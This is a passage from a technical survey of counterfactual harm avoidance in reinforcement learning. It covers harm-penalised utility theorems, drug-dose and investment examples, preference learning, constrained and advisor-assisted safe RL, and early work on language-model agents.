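An artificial agent runs a similar risk if it uses a counterfactual model before training it properly. In the first bandit with σ = 30, Kim and colleagues measured a bias as large as the gradient when the model was untrained. The bias rose to 1.43 times the gradient partway through training and fell to 0.0025 times by the end. In their bandit experiments, they finished training the model before the policy learned from it.

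## Whether an ordinary reward can encode harm avoidance

To make an agent more careful, designers have to change its objective. In the treatment example, subtracting λ times the one-sided regret from expected utility was enough to make the agent prefer treatment 1. But calculating that regret requires a causal model, and most reinforcement learners have only a reward. Richens and colleagues argue that adjusting an ordinary reward, for example by penalizing deaths under treatment 2 more than deaths under treatment 1, cannot produce the same behaviour in general.

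### The harm-penalised utility

They propose a different objective, the harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λh(a, x, y)

Here x is the context (everything known before the action, such as the patient's medical history), y is the outcome, and h is the counterfactual harm that action a caused, given x and y. By the harm-benefit theorem, an agent that maximises V counts each unit of benefit once and each unit of harm 1 + λ times. With λ = 1, it accepts a unit of harm only in return for at least two units of benefit.

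A factual objective, by contrast, is the expected value of a function J(a, x, y) that the designers fix in advance, such as an ordinary reward or cost. J can score the same outcome differently depending on the agent's action.

This lets the designer copy V. In the treatment example, let J be 1 for a recovery, 0 for a death without treatment or under treatment 1, and −λ/2 for a death under treatment 2. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, so its expected J is 0.8 − 0.2 × λ/2 = 0.8 − 0.1λ, which equals its expected harm-penalised utility. The same method works in any single environment with a known SCM, because h has one value for each combination of action, context and outcome, and expected harm is a function of context and action. The designer can calculate h once, subtract λh from the utility, and train the agent on the result with any standard algorithm.

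The penalty of λ/2 is correct only because half of the patients who die under treatment 2 would have lived untreated. If that share changes, the penalty is wrong, even though the survival rates may stay the same.

### What the theorems state

The argument of Richens and colleagues uses four definitions:

- An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.
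- An objective is strictly harmful if at least one policy that maximises it takes a strictly harmful action.
- An outcome shift is a change in the mechanism or the noise that produces the outcome.
- A utility function is outcome dependent for a set of actions if the best outcome under each action is better than the worst outcome under any other.

Outcome dependence is a weak condition. A patient's utility would violate it if, for example, she would rather die treated than live untreated.

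Theorem 1 in their paper is the harm-benefit theorem. Theorem 2 states that the harm-penalised utility is not strictly harmful in any environment, for any positive λ. This is because another action with at least as much expected utility and less expected harm would have a higher V, so the agent would have chosen it instead. The proof assumes that the agent calculates h from the true SCM and, after a shift, from the new one.

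Theorem 3 concerns an agent that maximises the person's expected utility. If that utility is outcome dependent for the default action and one other action, some shift in the outcome probabilities makes the objective strictly harmful. To prove this, Richens and colleagues choose probabilities that give both actions the same expected utility, and make the two actions' outcomes uncertain and independent of each other. The default would then sometimes have turned out better, so the other action has positive expected harm, while the default has none. The agent is indifferent between them and may take the harmful one.

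Theorem 3 is weaker than it sounds, because a maximiser of expected utility can take a strictly harmful action only when that action exactly ties with a less harmful one. Breaking ties in favour of the less harmful action would prevent this. If treatment 2 cured 81% of patients instead of 80%, choosing it would not be strictly harmful, no matter how many of the patients it killed would have lived without treatment.

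Theorem 4 extends the result to every factual objective if the utility is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions. The argument uses two environments with the same outcome statistics but different harms. Environment A is the original treatment example. In environment B, the treatments swap roles, so treatment 1 kills some patients who would have lived and treatment 2 fails only on patients who would have died anyway.

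| Action | Survival in A and B | Harm in A | Harm in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0 |

The expected value of J depends only on the survival rates, so J ranks the treatments in the same order in both environments. If J includes an extra penalty for deaths under one treatment, the agent chooses the other, but treatment 1 is strictly harmful in B and treatment 2 is strictly harmful in A. Without an extra penalty, the treatments tie, and the agent may choose the harmful one in either environment.

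The general proof builds such pairs by moving probability between combinations of outcomes. The earlier example with more allergies among robust patients did this for treatment 2, raising its expected harm from 0.1 to 0.15 without changing the survival rates.

Unlike Theorem 3, this result does not depend on ties. Suppose treatment 2 improves in environment B until it cures 85% of patients, still without harming anyone. With the surcharge at λ = 1, treatment 2 scores 0.85 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.775 and treatment 1 scores 0.8, so the agent would still choose treatment 1, which cures fewer people and kills some who would have lived.

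### Testing the premises

The theorem's statement omits an exception. A reward of 1 for the default and 0 for every other action never leads to a strictly harmful action, because no action can cause less harm than the default. The proof shows that J must rank some pair of non-default actions wrongly, but this matters only if the agent takes one of them. Such a reward would be useless in medical software, which would never treat anyone, but a milder version has some value. If the agent has only the default and one alternative, a small fixed penalty for departing from the default prevents strictly harmful actions in every environment, because the agent then departs only when the alternative has the higher expected utility. The problem arises when the agent must choose between two alternatives to the default.

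Theorem 4 also assumes that the reward stays fixed when the environment changes, so the agent may retrain after the shift, but only with the same J. In practice, designers can revise a reward, and they could recalculate the right penalties if they knew the new SCM. But they could not tell from survival rates alone that a revision was necessary.

The harm-penalised utility has the same problem. An agent that experimented freely in environments A and B would collect the same data in both, so it could not tell which treatment had the higher V. The agent avoids harm only if someone supplies the correct structural causal model (SCM). The theorems therefore compare an objective that is given new causal knowledge after every shift with one that is given none, and much of the first objective's advantage comes from that knowledge.

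The theorem also places no limit on how unfavourable the shift can be. For each reward, some change in the environment makes that reward strictly harmful, but the theorem doesn't show how likely that change is.

Finally, the default is taken as given. If treatment 2 is standard practice and serves as the default, its harm is 0 and the harm of treatment 1 is 0.16, as calculated earlier. Treatment 1 is then the strictly harmful choice in the original environment, so a reward that favours it fails even without a shift.

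A standard reinforcement learning agent can learn to avoid harm from an ordinary reward if its environment is stable and its designers understand it. But no single ordinary reward remains safe however the causes of outcomes change, unless it makes the agent always choose the default action. Avoiding harm still requires counterfactual reasoning, but the designer can do that reasoning when writing the reward.

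### The investment assistant

Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference between harm aversion and risk aversion with an investment. Alice invests 80 dollars and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and a standard deviation of 100 dollars. Her AI assistant can do one of three things:

- multiply the investment by any K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K
- make a clever trade that adds 10 dollars to the return with certainty
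- cancel the investment and give her back 80 dollars

The default is to leave the investment alone, which is the same as K = 1.

| Agent | Maximises | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Return maximiser | Expected return | Multiplies by 20 |
| Risk-averse | Expected return minus β times its variance | Multiplies by at least 1.6 if β is below 0.003125, otherwise cancels |
| Harm-averse | Expected return minus λ times expected harm | Multiplies by 20 if λ is below about 11.9, otherwise makes the trade |

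The return maximiser raises Alice's expected return to 2,000 dollars, but it also turns a 100-dollar loss into a 2,000-dollar loss. The risk-averse agent never makes the clever trade, even though the trade cannot leave her worse off. Its objective penalises the trade for the variance of Alice's own investment, which the trade did not cause. With a large β, the agent cancels the investment instead. Alice would have made more than 80 dollars in 58% of cases, so cancelling causes an expected harm of about 51 dollars.

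The harm-averse agent distinguishes between losses that it causes and losses that would have happened anyway. As calculated earlier, each extra multiple of the investment adds 100 dollars to the expected return and 8.33 dollars to the expected harm, so the agent favors multiplying as long as λ is below about 12. This is a weakness, because even with λ = 10, when the agent requires eleven dollars of benefit for every dollar of harm, it still multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice could not afford to lose 2,000 dollars, her assistant would need to be averse to risk as well as harm.

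An ordinary reward can encode this kind of harm aversion well. If the assistant multiplied the investment by K and the return was y, then leaving it alone would have returned y/K. When K is above 1 and y is a loss, the assistant caused a fraction (K − 1)/K of it, so the reward can subtract λ times that fraction of every loss. If the assistant cancelled an investment, the designer can look up what it would have earned. This reward stays correct when the distribution of returns changes and fails only if the mechanism changes, for example if Alice's larger investment starts to move the market. A designer may have good reason to think that unlikely. In medicine, a patient's survival under one treatment does not similarly reveal what another treatment would have done.

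### Choosing a drug dose

Their second application uses data from real trials. Aripiprazole is an antipsychotic drug, and a meta-analysis of randomised trials estimated how much patients' symptoms improve at each daily dose. The model is

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

where a is the dose in milligrams, y is the improvement on a standard symptom scale, and f is a curve that lets the benefit level off and then decline. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary, with means of 0.937 and −1.156 and variances of 0.03 and 0.10. The remaining noise, ε, covers everything unrelated to the drug. Utility is the improvement itself, and the default is a dose of zero.

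Average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the harm-penalised utility is highest at 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues also report that a lower dose can cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect. That dose is about 16.3 mg. These values follow from their parameters and formula for expected harm, with harm measured in points on the symptom scale.

| Daily dose | Average improvement | Expected harm | Change from 19.3 mg |
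|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.0052 | |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 0.0012 | 0.9% less effect, 77% less harm |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 0.0005 | 2% less effect, 90% less harm |

The expected harm was tiny to begin with, so the percentages overstate the advantage of the lower doses. Going from 19.3 to 16.3 mg reduces expected harm by less than 0.005 points and average improvement by about 0.2 points, more than 40 times as much. Richens and colleagues defend large values of λ by arguing that medicine requires benefits to far outweigh harms. Even so, the figures are better evidence that harm aversion can change a dose than that the usual dose is dangerous.

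They also depend on the assumption, which trials cannot be used to check, that each patient has the same ε with and without the drug, so that it cancels when we compare the two outcomes. If the two values of ε were instead independent, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the trial results would look exactly the same, but the expected harm at 19.3 mg would be about 2.07 points, some 400 times as much. Lowering the dose to 17.3 mg would reduce it by only 1%, and an agent with λ = 100 would not prescribe the drug at all. The real situation is probably between these two cases, since a patient's condition before treatment affects both outcomes but does not fully determine them.

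The calculation also assumes that the variation in θ₁ and θ₂ comes from differences between patients, although in a meta-analysis some of it may come from differences between trials. It further assumes that the two coefficients are independent. Because utility includes only symptoms, a side effect such as restlessness does not count as harm.

### Learning the reward from people

Designers could instead let people judge what is harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of trajectory segments (short stretches of behaviour), and an algorithm fits a reward function that makes their choices likely. If the raters dislike harm, the reward might encode that dislike without anyone writing down an SCM. Richens and colleagues consider a health assistant whose reward includes feedback from clinicians who compare its actions with standard treatment.

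What the algorithm learns depends on how it interprets the choices. Most algorithms assume that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the segment with less regret, defined as

regret = sum over the segment of V\*(Sₜ) − Q\*(Sₜ, Aₜ)

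Here V\* and Q\* are the V₀ and Q₀ of the performance difference lemma, with the best policy as the reference. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

1/(1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

Suppose one segment shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends before the crash, while another shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher partial return because it excludes the crash. The second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

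Good evidence supports the regret model in simple settings. In a grid world, it predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. Knox and colleagues also prove that an unlimited number of choices that follow the regret model would identify a reward with the same best policies as the raters' own, which partial return does not guarantee.

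But this is a form of policy regret, so it has no default and does not hold the noise fixed. Buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins, because the model is designed to exclude luck. Treatments 1 and 2 both have zero policy regret, so a rater who followed the model exactly would choose between them at random, and an algorithm could not learn from her choices which is more harmful.

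The result can also be less adaptable than an ordinary reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return. The algorithm then learns each action's advantage over the best policy, Q\* − V\*, and treats it as a reward. If it learns the advantages exactly, the best policies stay the same, as the performance difference lemma implies, and the best action in every state earns 0. But the advantages depend on the environment they were learned in. If the recovery rate under treatment 2 later fell to 40%, an agent retrained with a reward of 1 for each recovery would abandon the treatment, whereas one retrained on the old advantages would still receive 0 for it, the highest reward any action can earn.

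Knox (2023), in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, suggests that developers of language models already do something similar. They usually fit a reward to comparisons of single responses and then train the model to score highly on each response, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This amounts to a discount factor of 0 if the score is a reward, but if it is an advantage, it already takes later turns into account. The training algorithm is the same either way, so reinterpreting the score would not make a model more careful.

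In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters could learn to apply a criterion that they would not use by themselves. They taught ten people to calculate regret in a grid world where a vehicle makes deliveries. The trained people's choices there matched the regret model significantly better than those of ten untrained people. When another group learned the method in the delivery world and then judged a different game, with a spaceship, the match did not improve significantly. The researchers suspect that the calculation tired people out, and note that untrained raters were already fairly close to the model. In these games the effect of every move was certain and the participants knew the rewards, so they could work out how an alternative would have ended, which a clinician judging harm usually cannot do.

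Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, build regret into a training method called RePO. They define regret as the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy that produced the response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, also trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses but does not account for which policy wrote them. With a model of 4 billion parameters, RePO won 55% of comparisons on one benchmark after a correction for length, while DPO won 33% and a third method, KTO, won 52%. KTO did better than RePO on two other benchmarks. The preference data were synthetic and language models judged the results, so the experiment does not test how people make judgements. It also did not measure harm, and RePO's regret is again an average over possible outcomes.

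Theorem 4 also applies to a reward learned from people, because the proof holds for any fixed J. Suppose clinicians judged harm directly and penalised a death under treatment 2 only when they thought the patient would have lived untreated. If they were right about how often that happens, the learned reward would include the correct extra penalty, but only for the environment in which they gave their ratings. If new ratings were collected after every change of environment, J would no longer be fixed and the theorem would not apply. But clinicians in environments A and B would see the same survival rates, so they would have good reason to give different ratings only if they had other evidence, such as a test that shows which patients were robust.

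## Training methods that penalise harm

An agent that penalises counterfactual harm needs information about how other actions would have turned out, which observed outcomes alone don't provide. One training method gets it by replaying events in a simulator with the same random noise. Another makes an assumption about how closely a patient's outcomes under different treatments are related.

### Violations the agent did not cause

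Designers often give an agent safety constraints as well as a reward. A self-driving truck might earn reward for reaching a parking space, but it must never hit anything. A standard method subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to the size of any violation times a weight w, called a Lagrange multiplier, and raises w until the violations stop. This fails if some violations are unavoidable. A truck that starts an episode at high speed one metre from a wall will hit the wall whatever it does, so w grows without limit and learning becomes unstable. Designers can avoid the problem by starting every episode from an easy position, but then the agent gets little practice close to danger.

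Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, penalise only the violations that the agent causes or makes worse. They adapt the definition of harm from Richens and colleagues, using a safe default policy π₀, such as braking as hard as possible. Let C(π, ε) be the worst violation from the current state onwards if the agent follows policy π. It is positive if the agent breaks the constraint and zero or negative if it stays safe. The harm at that state is

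E[max{0, C(π, ε) − max{0, C(π₀, ε)}}]

If the truck hits the wall no harder than it would have if it had braked, the harm is 0. Without the inner maximum, an agent that safely passed one metre from a wall would incur a penalty whenever braking would have kept it three metres away.

Vaskov and colleagues require the largest harm in an episode to be zero on average. The default policy always meets this constraint, so w does not have to rise forever. They compare this constraint with two weaker ones. Suppose, for example, that the truck approaches an obstacle and can brake or swerve. Braking fails if there is ice straight ahead, and swerving fails if there is ice to the side. There is a 20% chance of ice in each place, but there is never ice in both.

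The weakest constraint allows the agent's average violation over all starting states to be as large as the default's. The agent may then crash where braking would have been safe, as long as it makes up for this in other episodes. A stricter constraint, the clipped conditional average treatment effect, compares the averages separately in every state the agent visits. It still allows swerving, because swerving and braking both fail 20% of the time. The harm constraint compares the two actions' outcomes when the ice is in the same place. It forbids swerving because in 20% of cases the truck would crash when it could have braked safely.

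Requiring zero harm is extreme, because it amounts to unlimited harm aversion. If the chance of ice to the side were only 1%, swerving would cut the crash rate from 20% to 1%, but the constraint would still forbid it because of that 1%. In the treatment example, the constraint would rule out treatment 2 even if no other treatment were available.

The formula handles sequences of actions well, including the surgeon's. It uses what actually happens after each state, so it assigns no harm to the incision in a successful operation. It also restarts the default from every state, so it counts the careless prescription as harmful.

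### The rover and the tractor-trailer

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy in thousands of copies of a simulator, which records the noise at every step.
2. From each state the agent visited, the simulator runs the default policy for four or five steps with the same noise. A learned estimate covers what would happen after that.
3. The algorithm calculates the harm at each state and finds the largest value from that state onwards.
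4. PPO makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to more harm than expected, with harm weighted by w.

The third step loses part of the formula's advantage because it credits each action only with harm calculated from the state in which the action is taken. If a truck is already going too fast for braking to prevent a crash, the method assigns zero harm both to steering clear of the wall and to hitting it as hard as a braking truck would. The agent then has only the ordinary reward as a reason to steer.

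In the first experiment, a rover drives through a U-shaped corridor on a surface whose friction varies between episodes. Its default is to brake and steer towards the middle, which cannot prevent a violation for half of the random starting states. In the second, a tractor-trailer parks among obstacles without knowing the trailer's exact dimensions. Its default is to brake without turning the wheel further, which fails for 22% of the starting states. Faster collisions count as worse violations.

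For most constraints, Vaskov and colleagues trained one agent on the severity of violations and another on their probability. They tested each agent from 20,000 starting states. In the table, "kept safe" is how often the agent avoided a violation when the default would have avoided one. "Harm" is the probability that the agent does worse than the default.

| Constraint | Rover: kept safe | Rover: harm | Trailer: kept safe | Trailer: harm |
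|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Behavior Specification (earlier method) | 96% | 6% | 93% | 18% |
| Instantaneous Constrained RL (earlier method) | 93% | 9% | 90% | 20% |
| No violations, easy starts (severity) | 93% | 10% | 91% | 18% |
| No violations, easy starts (probability) | 96% | 5% | 94% | 16% |
| Default's average over all starts (severity) | 96% | 6% | 80% | 23% |
| Default's average over all starts (probability) | 97% | 4% | 93% | 19% |
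| Default's average in each state (severity) | 97% | 5% | 92% | 14% |
| Default's average in each state (probability) | 98% | 3% | 93% | 18% |
| Counterfactual harm (severity) | 96% | 5% | 94% | 11% |
| Counterfactual harm (probability) | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

In both environments, the agents that did best were trained with a harm constraint, and they also reached their goals most often, in 99% of cases for the rover and 93% for the trailer. But the best version of the constraint differed between the two environments. For the rover, the severity version was no better than forbidding violations and starting from easy positions. Vaskov and colleagues suggest that the probability version did badly with the trailer because zero harm there requires braking at exactly the maximum, which an agent that draws its actions at random rarely does.

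The results are encouraging but early. The table gives one figure for each method and omits the spread between training runs, so a gap of one or two points may be chance. The agents trained with a harm penalty also had an advantage on the harm measure, because Vaskov and colleagues used the same default for training and testing. But with the trailer, the severity version also had the fewest and mildest violations overall, a comparison that does not depend on the default.

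The extra simulation added 5% to the training time for the rover and 25% for the trailer. It was possible only because the simulator was the environment itself and its noise could be observed. A hand-written default was also enough. Some of the violations that went unpenalised were avoidable, because some agents found safe manoeuvres where the default failed. This happened more often with the trailer than with the rover.

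### Subtracting a harm rate from the reward

Hospitals cannot observe how the same patient would have fared under a different treatment, so in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi estimate harm from records. Their motivating example has four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives a total outcome of 18 + 12 = 30, but each time it leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would have, a harm rate of 1/2. Surgery followed by medication gives 18 + 11 = 29 and lowers the harm rate to 1/4.

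Avoiding the second operation spares two patients harm, but other patients would have gained from it. By the harm-benefit theorem, their total loss is one point more than the harm avoided.

The method has two stages. The first changes the rewards in the records:

1. Estimate the mean and variance of the outcome for each action in each state.
2. Estimate the harm rate of the recorded action a against a reference action r, which is Φ((mᵣ − mₐ)/s) if outcomes are normally distributed. Here mₐ and mᵣ are the mean outcomes, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between one patient's two outcomes.
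3. Subtract β times the harm rate from the recorded outcome.

The value of s depends on the correlation between a patient's two outcomes, which has to be assumed because it cannot be estimated from the records. Suppose surgery has a mean outcome of 2 and medication a mean of 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two outcomes are uncorrelated. Then s is √2 and the harm rate of surgery is about 24%. With β = 3, surgery is worth 2 − 3 × 0.24 = 1.28 and remains the better choice. With β = 5, it is worth 0.8, so the agent prefers medication.

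The second stage applies fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm for learning from records, to the adjusted rewards. It sets every action value to 0, then repeatedly fits a function to predict the adjusted reward plus γ times the highest current action value in the next state. Other algorithms for learning from records would also work, because the penalty depends only on the state and the action, which makes the adjusted reward an ordinary reward. The adjusted reward must be recalculated if the causes of outcomes change.

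Li and colleagues bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy under the penalised objective. The bound is the sum of three terms, which come from errors in the estimated harm rate, the finite number of records, and the finite number of iterations. They also bound the difference in harm between the two policies, provided that near-ties for the best action are rare. A learned policy can satisfy both bounds and still harm many people, because the best policy itself may do so when β is small. Both bounds also assume that the estimated harm rates approach the true ones, which more records cannot ensure if the assumed correlation is wrong. The bounds are also loose, since with γ = 0.9 the formula multiplies any error in the harm rate by at least 400.

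In simulations with known mechanisms, the method reduced harm, but the trade-off depended heavily on β. The results are averages over 100 repetitions of a simulation with linear equations, where harm is the average loss of immediate outcome.

| Policy | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No harm penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
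| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Random actions | 1.548 | 0.134 |

The smallest penalty reduced harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 did not reduce harm further, and the outcome at 0.9 was worse than that of random actions. A caption in the paper gives β = 0.5 for results that the supplement lists under β = 0.1, so the exact values may be unreliable. In a nonlinear simulation, β = 0.6 reduced harm from 0.096 to 0.067 and the outcome by 1%, while β = 0.9 reduced harm to 0.035 and the outcome by 11%.

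Li and colleagues then used data on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 monthly measurements and four possible drug combinations. One combination served as the reference. Without a penalty, the learned policy had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. The policy that generated the records had an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%. Depending on the assumed correlation, the penalised policies did as follows:

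| β | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.32–5.70 | 12–13% |
| 5 | 5.09–5.25 | 8–11% |
| 7 | 4.90–5.10 | 7–8% |

The penalty at least halves the estimated harm rate, a large improvement for a loss of 6–19% in the outcome. But the harm rates were not observed. They come from the same kind of model that supplied the penalty, so the experiment shows only that the algorithm reduces its own estimate of harm. The estimate for the unpenalised policy is also the same for every assumed correlation, although the formula would normally give different values. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have varied the correlation in training but not when scoring that policy.

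### Costs now and harms later

Li and colleagues compare only immediate outcomes, so their harm rate can count a treatment as harmful even if it benefits everyone in the end. Their linear simulation contains such a case. A patient's state is a number x, and higher values improve the outcomes of untreated patients. Treatment changes the immediate outcome by −0.6x and raises the next state by 0.3.

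If x is 0.1, treatment lowers the patient's outcome by 0.06 now. If she is never treated again, the higher state adds 0.12 to her next outcome and 80% of the previous amount at each later step, for a discounted total of about 0.39 with γ = 0.9. Every patient in this state therefore gains about 0.33 overall. But the harm rate is 1 because every patient is worse off at first, so any β above 0.33 would outweigh the gain. This may be one reason the outcome fell so far as β rose.

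The opposite error occurs if the harm comes late, as with the drug that slowly damages the liver. The harm penalty for prescribing that drug is zero. Fitted Q-iteration still takes later outcomes into account, so the agent has the usual reason to avoid the drug if it lowers the expected return. But between two drugs with the same expected return, the agent would prefer the one whose harms appear years later to the one whose harms appear at once.

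Defining the outcome as a patient's health at the end of a course of treatment would help. But the learner would then have to estimate how the patient would have fared after a different course, for which there may be few records. Vaskov and colleagues count delayed violations, which they can do because their simulator can run the default forwards in time.

### Refraining hides the evidence

Both methods learn from harm that has already happened, either in a simulator or in other people's records. Without a simulator or records, an agent can learn only from its own actions, so it has to cause some harm before it can learn to avoid it. Once it stops taking an action, it gets no more evidence about that action, so it may never discover that avoiding it was a mistake.

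In the treatment example, a doctor's software that leaves patients untreated learns who is robust, because robust patients recover, but not who is allergic to treatment 2. If it estimates that half of all patients are allergic, when the true share is a fifth, it predicts that treatment 2 will save 50% of patients, the same as doing nothing. It also predicts that 25% of all patients would die from the treatment but live without it. With any harm aversion, it will never prescribe treatment 2, and observing more untreated patients will not correct its estimate.

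Imagining the outcome does not solve this by itself, because any regret the software calculated for treating a patient would depend on the same wrong allergy rate. Yang and colleagues' limit on the probability of harm has the same weakness, since that probability also comes from the model. Imagined regret works if the model has learned the dangerous action's effects from another source. Even the counterfactual models of Kim and colleagues, which are easier to train than ordinary ones in some environments, would have to extrapolate to a kind of harm missing from their training data.

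### Overriding dangerous actions

A safety mechanism can stop a dangerous action before it happens and penalise the agent for proposing it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, an algorithm that does this. It uses a backup policy that is safe from the starting state, though it may earn little reward. For each action the agent proposes, SAILR estimates the probability of disaster if the agent took that action and the backup then took over. If this exceeds the probability if the backup acted immediately by more than a threshold η, the backup acts instead. SAILR then records a penalty of 1 and the end of the episode in the agent's training data.

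Suppose η is 5 percentage points and the backup is to brake. If braking has a 2% risk of a crash and accelerating has a 10% risk, the algorithm overrides the acceleration. If the car is already skidding and braking has a 90% risk, it allows a turn with a 92% risk. A limit on total risk would forbid both the braking and the turn, even though the car has to do something. Vaskov and colleagues ignore unavoidable violations for a similar reason.

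The difference between the two risks is the action's expected signed regret against the backup, when only disasters count as harm and the backup takes over after the action. By the performance difference lemma, a policy whose actions never add to the backup's risk is at least as safe as the backup. Wagener and colleagues use this to prove that the learned policy is almost as safe as the backup even after the designers remove the override. However, the agent cannot learn good strategies that the rule would block. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If the rule would interrupt the best policy with a discounted probability of 1%, the learned policy's return could be lower than the best policy's by up to 2, plus any error in learning.

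SAILR's rule uses only averages, so experiments can in principle provide all the data required to apply it, which is not true of counterfactual harm. For the same reason, the rule would not prevent treatment 2 from killing allergic patients who would have lived without treatment. If the backup is no treatment, the rule would never block treatment 2, because treatment 2 lowers the risk of death from 50% to 20%.

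Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR in two simulations. In one, a robot earns reward for driving fast around a circle but must stay inside a region narrower than the circle. In the other, a two-legged running robot must keep one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had far fewer violations during training than the standard methods, by orders of magnitude for the runner. One simple override rule, based on the predicted height after the next action, prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. This is probably because the rule blocked every action in some states, so the agent could not learn which of them was safe.

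SAILR also needs a definition of unsafe states and a reasonable estimate of the backup's risks before training starts. Underestimating those risks lets the agent do harm, while overestimating them blocks safe actions, so the agent never learns that they are safe.

### Irreversible actions and advice

Some mistakes are permanent, and an agent that starts with no knowledge cannot reliably avoid them. Suppose it has to press one of two buttons. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever, but nothing shows which is which. If the agent presses the left button with probability p, it presses the bad button with probability p when the left one is bad and 1 − p when the right one is bad. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so in one of the two cases the expected loss over T steps is at least T/2, and the average loss per step does not shrink as T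 grows.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls such situations traps. Most guarantees of low policy regret assume either that there are no traps or that the agent can start again after falling into one. A robot in a simulator can easily start again, but an agent treating a patient or managing a company's only copy of a database cannot.

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand over any decision to an advisor. The agent knows that its environment is one of a finite set of finite-state MDPs, and it learns which one partly by watching the advisor. She proves an upper bound on the agent's regret, assuming that the advisor never takes an action that loses long-term value and always has at least some minimum chance of taking the best action. The advisor can be inefficient but must already know how to avoid traps.

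Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent must ask for help when the payoff of each decision is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, because a single catastrophe ruins everything. Even a 99.9% chance of safety in each round gives only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000.

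"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, both the regret and the rate of asking can fall towards zero if the mentor follows a rule that an algorithm could learn if there were no risk of catastrophe. For example, a mentor might approve a drug for patients above a certain weight in whole kilograms. The agent then needs to ask only about weights between the heaviest patient the mentor has refused and the lightest it has approved.

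*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to MDPs with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. Their agent applies what it has learned in one state to similar states, so it needs a measure of similarity that reflects danger. A measure based on appearance would fail for two bottles that look alike if one held water and the other acid.

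These proofs concern policy regret, and none involves counterfactual harm. Advice from a mentor lets the agent learn about a disaster without causing one, but the agent's caution then depends on the mentor's. A mentor who judges treatments by survival rates would have no reason to steer the agent from treatment 2 to treatment 1.

### Language-model agents

The experiments on counterfactual harm described here used simulated vehicles, simulated patients and synthetic medical records. No published experiment appears to have used counterfactual regret or harm to train a language-model agent, such as a program that writes and runs computer commands.

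*RLVP* (2026), the closest work to training with a counterfactual regret penalty, rewards an agent for completing a task and penalises it for breaking fixed rules on the way. The rules include reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that somebody has just refused. Agents trained only on task success learned to solve small test tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the penalty, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high.

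On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold over five training runs. The model was small (4 billion parameters) and almost never completed a task, with or without the penalty, so the result shows that training can suppress certain actions but not that a capable agent would stay useful. The penalty also doesn't compare the outcome with a default, so an agent that deletes a file gets the same penalty even if a scheduled clean-up would have removed the file a minute later.

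To make that comparison, a learner has to decide what counts as an alternative action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is difficult for language models because a model's action is implicit in the text it writes, and many different texts amount to the same action. Earlier work changed single tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces one at a time, and held the random choices behind the other tokens fixed. Changing "delete" to "remove" in this way doesn't produce a meaningful alternative. Pona and colleagues instead define counterfactuals by high-level features of the action that matter to the user. They tested this on text-based games and text generation, but did not use it to train agents to avoid harm.

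The learner would also need to predict the outcome of the alternative. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and phones. An agent could use such a model to predict the effects of a destructive command without running it. But the simulator predicts what generally follows an action, whereas counterfactual harm also depends on hidden facts about the actual case, such as whether a backup of the deleted file existed.

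## What the learner must know of the causal model

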